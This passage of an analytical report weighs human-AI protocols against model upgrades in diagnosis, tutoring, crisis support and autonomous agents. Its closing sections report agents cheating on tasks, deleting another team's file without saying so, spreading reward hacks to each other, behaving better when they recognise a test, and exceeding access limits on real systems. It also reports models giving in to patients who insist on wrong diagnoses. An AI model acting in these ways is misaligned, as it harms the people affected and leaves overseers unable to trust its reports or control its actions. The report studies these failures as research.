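The participants went wrong mainly because they were too sure of their own judgement. The researchers estimate that correcting this would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. In an earlier experiment, radiologists became more accurate when they saw a confident AI prediction and less accurate when they saw an uncertain one, according to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. For them, a better rule might be to hide the uncertain predictions.

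#### What happens with a better model?

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. They had the new model rate about 5,000 of the statements and assumed that people would respond to its ratings as they had to GPT-4o's.

| Estimated share correct | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
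| People decide everything and see its rating | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| The AI decides if confident, otherwise people | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Statements left to people under the last rule | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, the handoff rule is hardly better than letting the AI decide everything. But for an organisation where people now make every decision, the rule adds 3.7 points, up from 1.6 with the older model, because overruling a better model is more often a mistake. Part of the newer model's improvement comes from web search, which belongs to the system around the model. Without web search, GPT-5.6 Sol alone scored 80.4%.

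The rule would be riskier in medicine or law. The researchers could calibrate the AI because they had correct answers for about 42,000 statements, and few hospitals have such a collection for every kind of case. When the AI is confident but wrong, nobody sees the error before it takes effect. The rule also treats all errors as equally bad, but a hospital might want a doctor to check any case where a mistake could kill, however confident the AI is.

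### When is a protocol worth its cost?

These studies suggest that a protocol is worth using when it supplies information that someone lacks, when people follow it, and when it saves more effort than it takes. This is a hypothesis drawn from very different experiments, and none varied the three conditions separately.

Asking questions has worked better than making people answer first, perhaps because questions provide new information. SymptomAI's questions brought out symptoms that the model needed to know about. People learn nothing new from writing down their own answer before seeing the AI's. That answer can still be useful if the next step uses it, for example by sending the case to a second doctor when the first doctor and the AI disagree.

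The Gap protocol also had little information to add. The researchers expected such a protocol to help when partners know different things, but they had mostly paired people from the same part of the company, who may have known much the same things. Copilot wrote its draft from their conversation and had little knowledge of the company to add.

Poor compliance can make a useful protocol harmful. Suppose a checklist prevents ten errors per 100 decisions when people use it properly, but the extra work causes three new errors per 100 whether or not they use it properly. The checklist then reduces errors by seven per 100 if everyone uses it properly, but adds one if only 20% do, because it prevents two and causes three. This problem wouldn't show up in a pilot with enthusiastic staff, so an organisation should measure what people do once the rule is routine, preferably by watching them rather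 than asking.

People are also more likely to skip a rule that slows them down. The fact-checking rule avoids this problem because the software divides up the cases, which leaves people with less to do. The Gap protocol, however, required a meeting, a conversation and a transcript before anyone started writing.

Education is an exception to the condition about effort. The tutoring rules in Turkey made pupils spend more time on each problem, and that effort was part of how they learned. A school should therefore weigh the extra effort against what pupils can later do without AI, because counting only the time saved on homework will favor the chatbot that gives away the answers.

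## How large are protocol gains beside the gains from newer models?

Few experiments have changed both the protocol and the model, so the table compares separate studies in medicine, law and education. It leaves out results without a starting score, such as the 10–28% rise in the quality of law students' work with o1-preview, because a relative rise can't then be converted into points. Where a change increased errors, the table gives the increase.

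| Study and change | Layer | Held fixed | Starting score | Change in points | Remaining error removed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breda and colleagues: AI asks questions first | Protocol | Gemini 2.0 Flash | about 47% | about +28 | 52% | Diagnosis among the AI's first five |
| Everett and colleagues: doctors answer before seeing the AI's analysis | Protocol | Customised GPT-4 | 85% | −3 | errors up 20% | Marks on written cases |
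| Cabitza and colleagues: same rule, knee scans | Protocol | The AI's advice | 84% | −7 | errors up 44% | Correct diagnosis |
| Cabitza and colleagues: same rule, ECGs | Protocol | The AI's advice | 82% | −16 | errors up 89% | Correct diagnosis |
| Bastani and colleagues: tutoring rules instead of plain chat | Protocol | GPT-4 | 42% | +22 | 39% | Practice problems, with AI |
| Bastani and colleagues: same change | Protocol | GPT-4 | 27% | +5 | 7% | Exam, without AI |
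| Magesh and Surani: legal research tools instead of GPT-4 alone | System, perhaps also model | Type of question | 57% | +9 to +26 | 21% to 60% | Answers without a hallucination |
| Schwarcz and colleagues: Vincent AI instead of o1-preview | System and model | Assignments | 96% | +3 | 73% | Assignments without a hallucination |
| Chang and colleagues: GPT-4o instead of Llama-3.1-8b | Model | Open chat | 67% | +17 | 52% | Physics answers by people with AI |
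| Oxford trial: GPT-4o instead of Llama 3 | Model | Written scenarios | 49% | +16 | 31% | Right course of action, model alone |
| Clio's benchmark: GPT-5 instead of o3 | Model | The test | 78% | +17 | 78% | No major factual error, model alone |

SymptomAI's questioning protocol produced the largest gain in points, while a model upgrade removed the largest share of errors. Protocols were the only changes in the table that made results worse, though the loss in the trial by Everett and colleagues could be due to chance.

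The model rows probably make upgrades look more helpful than they are in practice, because two of the three come from tests of the model alone. GPT-4o's 16-point lead over Llama 3, for example, did not clearly help users in the Oxford trial. SymptomAI's figure may also be too high, because the open-chat version was not told to list five diagnoses.

### Why an average would mislead

The six protocol rows average a gain of about 5 points. Three of them test the rule that doctors answer before they see the AI's advice, and all three show losses. A hospital could just as reasonably call the opposite order the protocol. Those losses would then become gains, and the average would rise to 13.5 points with the same data.

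The outcomes also differ too much to combine. The Turkish tutoring rules removed 39% of errors in practice and 7% in the exam, and only the exam shows what pupils could do by themselves. In the comparison of Vincent with o1-preview, the gain of only 3 points amounts to a 73% reduction in errors because few assignments contained a hallucination. The comparison found 14 hallucinations in total.

The average gain from switching models would depend on which models researchers compared, and the gap between Llama-3.1-8b and GPT-4o is probably wider than the gap in a routine upgrade.

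### A simulated panel of doctors

A better comparison varies both the protocol and the model on the same cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It tests MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that can run on models from different companies, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each case, the AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another model holds the full case file and releases a finding only when the AI asks for it.

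MAI-DxO makes a single model play five roles:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest conditions, with probabilities, and updates it after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate those conditions.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to reveal much.
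- Dr. Checklist checks that the names of tests are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The roles debate and then agree on the next step. In one version, software also estimates the price of each test before the panel orders it, and the panel can cancel the test. One patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser, confirmed it with a blood test and got the diagnosis right for $795.

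MAI-DxO is a system around the model, because no person does anything differently. However, it has much in common with a protocol, including set steps, a checklist and a rule to look for contrary evidence. The 2025 results for o3 were:

| How o3 worked | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
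| Several panels, with another to choose the final answer | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The single panel's gain of 3.3 points was not statistically significant, but the panel cut costs by 40%. Across all the models Nori and colleagues tested, the panel added 11 points on average, and weaker models gained more. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 under the simple prompt added 29 points (from 49.3% to 78.6%). Part of the panel's gain may come from better instructions in general, since the simple prompt contained little more than instructions for ordering tests and asking questions.

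#### The 2026 results

Microsoft published an updated study in *Science* in October 2026. The Ukrainian technology journalist Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, gives results for three models on the difficult cases:

| | Simple prompt | With the panel | Effect of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | about 69% | about 23 points |
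| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% | about 4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | about 87% | about 15 points |

Switching from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5 and from the simple prompt to the panel added about 37 points in total. If the model upgrade comes first, it adds about 33 points and the panel adds 4. If the panel comes first, it adds about 23 points and the upgrade adds 14. Averaged over the two orders, the upgrade adds about 23 points and the panel 13.

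With GPT-5.5 as the new model, the split is much closer. Going from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone to GPT-5.5 with the panel adds about 41 points. By the same averaging, 22 of those points come from the upgrade and 19 from the panel. So even on one set of cases, which change matters more depends on the new model.

On more typical cases from an American emergency department, the panel added little or nothing. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it. These cases are closer to what most doctors see, so the 15-point gain on rare and puzzling illnesses is weak evidence that the panel would help in ordinary care.

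Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 83% on the difficult cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult references. On the emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that physicians without references scored 22% on the difficult cases. Access to textbooks and web searches was associated with a 14-point gain for the physicians, more than three times what the panel added for GPT-5.

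The physicians and MAI-DxO each worked alone in this comparison, so the 47-point lead does not show how well a doctor would decide with the AI's help. Specialists, who would normally take on the hardest cases, did not take part. The test also removed the main difficulty of the Oxford trial, because the model that held the case file never forgot a symptom or misunderstood a question.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where consenting patients will talk to the system while receiving normal care. Researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. This would test the system with real patients, but the study as described would still not measure what doctors do after seeing its advice.

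In an earlier *Science* study of patients at the same hospital, researchers compared an OpenAI reasoning model, also working alone, with GPT-4 and with doctors at three points between arrival and admission. *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*, from The Public's Radio, reports that the newer model matched or often outperformed both.

### Scores on health conversations

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, measures how models reply to people rather than whether they can solve a case. Doctors wrote marking criteria for each of its 5,000 health conversations, and an AI grades the model's next reply against them. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%, GPT-4o 32% and o3 60%. GPT-5 reached 67% in August 2025. Going from GPT-4o to o3 removed 41% of the gap to a perfect score, and going from o3 to GPT-5 removed 18% of what was left.

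Some conversations leave out a fact that the model needs, and replies score higher if they ask for it. Models in the original test did worse on these conversations than on ones about when to send someone to emergency care. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said the model was more likely than earlier models to ask questions and point out possible problems. If so, part of the rise in health scores may come from behaviour that a developer would once have had to impose with a protocol.

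HealthBench can't show how much such questions help, because the conversation ends with the reply that the AI grades, before anyone answers the question or makes a decision. SymptomAI had real users, but its newer models never interviewed them. Neither study ran the experiment that would matter most here, in which people talk to an old and a new model in open chat and researchers count how often each model asks for the missing fact.

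### A patient who insists on the wrong diagnosis

Models can also differ in how they respond to pressure from users. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) put nine models through the same conversation. Each model read a patient's account of the symptoms and listed its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then claimed three times to have a particular illness, without adding any symptoms, and the model gave a new list after each message.

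The researchers used 1,391 cases and varied how far the patient's claimed diagnosis was from the truth. It was either a plausible alternative, an unrelated disease, or an illness they had made up, such as "Avernex syndrome". On average, the models moved the patient's wrong diagnosis to the top of their list in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative.

| Model | Adopted a plausible but wrong diagnosis | Adopted an invented illness |
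|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.7% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | | 50.0% |
| Average of all nine models | 32.1% | |

The seven models other than Claude and GPT adopted the plausible diagnosis in about 38% of conversations on average, with each model weighted equally. On invented illnesses, the 50-point gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma-3-27B is larger than any effect in the first table, and both models were tested under the same conversation rules. But these two models are the extremes, and a patient is much more likely to insist on a real disease than on an invented one.

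The comparison between the two Google models is more useful because MedGemma is a version of Gemma with extra medical training. When the patient proposed a plausible alternative, Gemma changed its leading diagnosis in 79.2% of conversations and MedGemma in 48.3%. In models of the same size, extra medical training was associated with changing the diagnosis less often, by about 31 percentage points.

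Even the better models were less stable than the adoption figures suggest. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations where the patient proposed a plausible alternative, usually to one the patient had not proposed. Some of these changes may have been improvements, because the first diagnosis was not always right. But a patient who expressed doubt without naming an illness caused more changes than most of those who named one, so the models often seem to have been reacting to the disagreement itself.

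The models' rate of agreement also depended on how the patient argued. When patients said they had a rare disease and that doctors had long dismissed them, the models agreed in 43.0% of conversations.

The study did not test a safeguard, such as software that gives a second copy of the model only the symptoms and shows the patient both opinions. This might protect users of a weak model more than users of Claude Sonnet 5, which would have fewer mistakes to prevent. The patients were also simulated, and in the Oxford trial simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones.

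### Three ways protocols and models could combine

The evidence from MAI-DxO bears on three hypotheses about what happens to protocols as models improve. The first is that a protocol adds the same gain to a better model as to a weaker one. The second is that a better model makes a protocol more valuable, as in the invented example at the start, where the protocol let people use more of the new model's knowledge. The third is that better models need protocols less, because they learn to ask and check without instructions.

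#### Do the gains add up?

A protocol that adds many points to a weaker model's score can't always add as many after a large model upgrade. The panel raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by about 23 points, and adding those points to GPT-5's 78.9% would exceed 100%.

More plausibly, the panel removes the same share of errors from every model. It removed about 42% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors. At that rate, GPT-5 would have scored 88% and GPT-5.5 84%. They actually scored about 83% and 87%, so the prediction was 5 points too high for GPT-5 and 3 points too low for GPT-5.5. With 304 cases, each score has a standard error of two or three points, so a constant share is a rough but reasonable first guess when nobody has tested a protocol with a new model.

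#### Do better models make protocols more valuable?

GPT-5.5 is the best example in favour of protocols. It did worse than the older GPT-5 when both were given a simple prompt, but better when both were used with the panel. Testing them only with the simple prompt would have suggested that the newer model was worse.

It's unclear why GPT-5.5 did so much worse by itself. It cost slightly more per case than with the panel, so ordering too few tests doesn't explain the gap. The panel may have helped it use knowledge that it didn't use with the simple prompt, as the hypothesis predicts. Or the simple prompt may have suited this model badly, and adding a few sentences might have helped as much as adding five simulated doctors. A third group with a longer ordinary prompt would show which explanation is right.

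The fact-checking experiment gives weaker support. The researchers estimate that the handoff rule helped more with the newer model, but only because it kept people from overruling the AI. The newer model did not help people make better use of what they knew.

#### Do better models absorb protocols?

In the 2025 results, the panel significantly improved the accuracy of every model except o3 and o4-mini. Both are reasoning models, which already work step by step, much as the panel makes other models do. Nori and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that both models already scored highly and so had less room to improve. Microsoft's researchers made the same point about the 2026 results, according to Сизов.

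The share of errors removed helps to separate the two explanations because it accounts for newer models having fewer errors to remove. The panel removed 42% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors but only 19% of GPT-5's, which suggests that GPT-5 already did some of what the panel adds. But it removed 54% of GPT-5.5's errors, which suggests the opposite. If models are learning to do what the panel adds, they are not doing so steadily from one release to the next.

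GPT-5.5 gained nothing from the panel on the emergency department cases, although about 15% of its answers were wrong. On ordinary cases, the model may already do alone whatever the panel could help it do. Or debate may be unable to solve the cases it got wrong, because the records lack the necessary facts or the recorded diagnosis is itself doubtful.

Developers can train a model to follow only some kinds of protocol. They can train it to ask when a headache began, for example, just as OpenAI planned to train its models to behave as they do in study mode. But training a model can't replace rules about what people do. A model can't supply the independent judgement of a second doctor. It could learn to withhold answers from pupils who would copy them, but the pupils could then open another chatbot.

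None of the three hypotheses fits all the results. The panel's effect on GPT-5 looks like absorption and its effect on GPT-5.5 looks like the opposite, though both models come from the same company. Organisations therefore have reason to retest a protocol after each upgrade.

### When a person stops adding accuracy

Most protocols assume that a person should make the final decision. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments to see when this improves performance. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

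People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI to start with. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse. The combination did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text, than on tasks that required a decision.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved modern chatbots, and the comparison between the two groups of studies is not randomised. But later trials fit the pattern. GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who used it, and with GPT-5.6 Sol, people who saw the AI's rating would have made more fact-checking errors than the AI alone. In OpenAI's work on HealthBench, doctors could improve replies from the September 2024 models, but their edits did not raise the scores of replies from the April 2025 models.

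*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* explains mathematically how this can happen. It splits the effect of AI advice into two parts:

> Benefit of the advice = value of the new information in it − loss from using it badly

If the loss is larger, the person would decide better without the advice.

How much new information the AI adds depends on overlap, the share of its evidence that the person already has. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient using different evidence, the chance is 83%.

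Suppose they look at the same X-ray and always reach the same verdict. The second flag then adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats it as independent confirmation will put the chance at 83% and may start treatment that the patient very likely doesn't need. The paper calls this mistake correlation neglect. The doctor-first order in the trial by Everett and colleagues created a similar risk when the AI repeated doctors' own diagnoses back to them.

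The same mistake explains why a better AI can make the doctor a liability. Imagine a doctor with two equally informative pieces of evidence and general background knowledge worth one more. A quarter of the AI's evidence is always something the doctor already has. The doctor weighs the AI's opinion correctly by its strength but counts the shared evidence twice. The figures below apply the paper's formulas to these invented numbers, and lower is better:

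| | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 0.333 |
| Weaker AI alone (four pieces, one shared) | 0.200 |
| Doctor with the weaker AI | 0.184 |
| Stronger AI alone (eight pieces, two shared) | 0.111 |
| Doctor with the stronger AI | 0.124 |

The doctor has a piece of evidence that the weaker AI lacks, and adding it reduces error more than the double counting increases it. The stronger AI already has both of the doctor's pieces of evidence, so the doctor adds only the double counting, and the AI does better alone. The upgrade still reduces the doctor's error from 0.184 to 0.124, but it improves the AI alone even more.

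A weak AI's advice can also be harmful. In the paper's model, a doctor who already has more than half of a weak AI's evidence may make worse decisions with its advice than without it. An upgrade can make the advice useful before a further upgrade makes the doctor unnecessary. If the overlap in evidence is very high, there is no useful stage in between.

The model leaves out much of what people do. It assumes that the doctor knows exactly how reliable the AI is, which few doctors do. It measures only the accuracy of a judgement, but a patient may also want a person to explain the options or take responsibility. It also leaves out the risk of a shared failure, in which the AI is wrong about thousands of patients in the same way. A hospital might accept some loss of average accuracy to avoid that risk.

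Protocols could keep their value as models improve. A protocol can reduce the loss from using advice badly, for example by showing the doctor which findings the AI has already counted. It can also reduce the overlap between the doctor's evidence and the AI's by having the doctor concentrate on what the AI can't observe, such as how ill the patient looks or whether they understood the question. The stronger AI in the example made the doctor redundant only because it had all of the doctor's evidence, but a doctor who has examined the patient may still know something that isn't in any written record.

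## Where should AI labs put their safety effort?

An AI lab can train its model to ask when a headache began, but the hospital decides whether its doctors examine the patient before they read the AI's opinion. So even if protocols prevented more harm than model upgrades, a lab might still do more good by improving its model, because it controls few of the protocols.

OpenAI describes its share of control in the Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers direct their own applications and users direct the model's work, both within those boundaries. The table applies this division to the layers in this report and adds models that anyone can download.

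| Who decides on... | In the lab's own app | In another company's product | With a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | The lab | The lab | The lab, unless someone retrains the model |
| Standing instructions and document search | The lab | The company, within the lab's limits | Whoever runs the model |
| Questions, warnings and other defaults | The lab | The company | Whoever runs the model |
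| Rules for staff or pupils | Employer, court or school | Employer, court or school | Employer, court or school |

Penda Health's AI Consult, for example, ran on an OpenAI model, but Penda decided when an alert would interrupt a clinician.

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms at home have no hospital to set a protocol for them, so if the company behind the app doesn't set one, probably nobody will. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 32% of adults said they had used AI for health information or advice in the past year.

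### What a lab can change without retraining

A lab can rewrite a chatbot's instructions, give the new version to a random half of its users and withdraw it if results get worse. The instructions in SymptomAI roughly halved the errors in the AI's lists of diagnoses without a change of model. But SymptomAI reports that the major consumer chatbots still leave the user in charge of a health conversation by default. Newer models may ask more questions unprompted, but they won't necessarily check for danger signs.

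Testing a protocol on people need not be expensive. The Oxford trial paid its 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. The researchers' and doctors' time must have cost far more, but a large AI company could easily afford both. Exam questions and simulated patients are cheaper, but they were a poor substitute for real participants in that trial.

Labs have published few such trials, and some only after release. OpenAI introduced study mode in 2025 and in 2026 published results from a randomised trial of it. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT for people in distress, it published scores for the chatbot's replies but no trial of what people did after reading them.

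### What remains when users skip the procedure

When a student leaves study mode and opens a new chat, the study mode instructions no longer apply, but anything OpenAI has trained into the model remains. Training also affects the model's behavior for people who use it through a hospital's or law firm's software, where the defaults of the lab's own app don't apply.

Suppose a protocol prevents half of the errors among people who follow it, and better model training prevents a fifth of everyone's errors. If 40% of people follow the protocol, each change prevents 20% of all errors. If fewer people follow it, the training prevents more errors than the protocol. A lab could measure the real figures in its own app.

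Protocols that exist only as written instructions also depend on the model following them. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 sometimes left out the required comparison. A lab that trains its models to follow instructions more reliably therefore strengthens protocols that other companies write. Software can enforce some protocols even when the model doesn't follow instructions, for example by hiding the AI's answer until a doctor has typed a diagnosis.

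### People in distress

OpenAI changed both its model and its product for people who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update of ChatGPT's default model to 3 October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports how the new version compared with older models:

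| | Undesired replies in real use, compared with the August GPT-5 | Undesired replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable replies in an automated test, previous GPT-5 → new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% → 97% |

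The company had also widened access to crisis hotlines, sent sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It doesn't report the separate effect of any of these measures, and the 65% figure for self-harm in real use combines the effects of the new model and "additional safeguards". So the figures are good evidence that training can prevent bad replies, but they don't show whether training helped people more than a reminder or a hotline number would.

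The automated test showed the largest improvement. By its scores, the update removed 89% of the failures on psychosis, 61% on self-harm and 94% on emotional reliance. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies, though they compared the update with a different model than the automated test did. The clinicians' ratings are a more independent check, because OpenAI used the same detailed definitions of a good reply to train the model and to track its performance. However, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

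OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. None of the three measures covers what happens to the person after the conversation. A better reply may still not persuade someone to call for help, just as many people in the Oxford trial saw a relevant condition and didn't name it.

#### Notes from earlier conversations

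A later update relied more on software around the model. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier warning signs. If someone hints at violence in one conversation and asks a related question in another, ChatGPT can take both into account. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use these notes.

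In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. In long single conversations, where the model could already read the earlier messages, they improved by 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm. Training probably produced most of the gains within single conversations. Across conversations, the notes and the training both contributed, and OpenAI doesn't separate their effects.

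These percentages are also hard to interpret without a starting score. If they are relative increases, a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to 76%, which removes about half of the failures, or from 20% to about 30%, which removes only about an eighth.

#### Why not pass every case to a person?

A human counsellor might do more for someone in danger than any reply from a chatbot, but the software would first have to identify that person. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,485 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake, so counsellors would spend most of their time on false alarms.

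Showing a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it does almost no harm, so it suits such a rare problem. A lab could also have the automatic flag trigger a gentle question, and offer a counsellor only if the answer suggests danger. That would reduce false alarms, but some people in danger would deny that they were.

### Agents that act alone

Most of the protocols in medicine, law and education assume that a person takes part in each decision. An agent, an AI that carries out a task by itself, might edit files or fill in web forms for an hour without consulting anyone. Its safety then depends mainly on the model and on the software that limits what it can see and do.

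Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one example, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan tested 20 models on the same 25 scenarios:

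| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

This is some of the strongest evidence for putting effort into the model. A company that replaced Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 would have seen 71% less cheating on these tasks without changing anything else, although the confidence interval for Opus 5.5's cheating rate is 1.2% to 7.8%. The results for downloadable models matter because their developers have little control over how people use them after release.

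No model is safest in every respect. In Gray Swan's tests, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The problem also occurs outside Gray Swan's scenarios. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

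#### Does the agent know it is in a test?

A low score could partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two versions of Claude Fable a task on which both tended to cheat, with or without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The experiment varied both the model and the text around it, so it has the same form as the two-by-two example at the start of this report:

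| Runs with cheating | Without the line | With the line | Effect of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |
| Effect of the newer model | −23 points | −46 points | |

The upgrade appears twice as effective when the model has been told about the benchmark. If Fable 5.2 also recognises tests without being told, its score on a public tracker may overstate how well it behaves in deployment. But it cheated less than Fable 5.1 even when neither model was told, so at least part of the improvement doesn't depend on being told. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single artificial task.

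#### Instructions and shared work

Telling an agent not to cheat can greatly reduce cheating without any retraining. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

The instructions didn't work equally well for every model. Eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more with instructions against it than without. A company that used one of those four would not have seen this in the average across all 22. The 24.5-point average also can't be compared directly with the 62-point gap in Gray Swan's results, because that gap is between the best and worst models and the tasks were different.

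What agents see of each other's work can affect safety about as much as the choice of model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

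Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the first cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with nothing in the shared record, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. Developers could therefore keep rejected work out of the shared record, but removing it later may be too late for agents that have already read it.

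#### Limiting access

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. The company says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

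Such a rule takes effect immediately, whichever model the agent runs on. But it makes the tests less like real use, so they may miss problems that occur only on live websites. It also can't fully solve the problem for customers, many of whom want agents because they can use the web.

Restrictions can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Either a correctly configured environment or a more careful model might have prevented the incidents, so labs have good reason to work on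 both.

#### Asking for permission

A handoff rule can also make an agent stop and ask a person before it takes a risky step, but the person is only involved in the decision if they read the request. Someone who has approved forty harmless requests in an hour may well approve the forty-first without reading it. Penda's clinicians had to view every red alert, but they usually didn't follow the advice fully.

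Approval rates alone don't show whether users are paying attention. Suppose 95 of every 100 requests are harmless. A careful user would approve 95% and stop all five harmful actions, while a user who never reads the requests would approve 100% and stop none. A lab could learn more by inserting some requests that look harmful but have no real effect and counting the refusals.

People might review an agent's requests for approval more carefully if it asked less often. The agent could read files and draft text freely, and ask only before it deletes something, spends money or sends a message. However, someone has to decide in advance which actions are risky, and a long series of steps that each seem harmless can also do damage.

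### Writing the rules into the model

Labs are also trying to train models to behave well where no procedure applies. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organises the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI argues that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance and added a section on using context to understand what people want.

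Some of this overlaps with what protocols do. A model that considers context carefully might notice that a patient hasn't said how a headache began, and a model that is honest about its uncertainty might explain why this matters. No script could list in advance every fact a patient might leave out. But a hospital can check a script by reading it, whereas it can check a model's judgement only by testing the model on many cases.

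The Spec could also make other organisations' protocols more reliable. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. If a clinic's software tells the model to ask about danger signs before it advises, a patient should not automatically be able to skip the questions, because the protocol would be useless if the model gave in to every impatient user.

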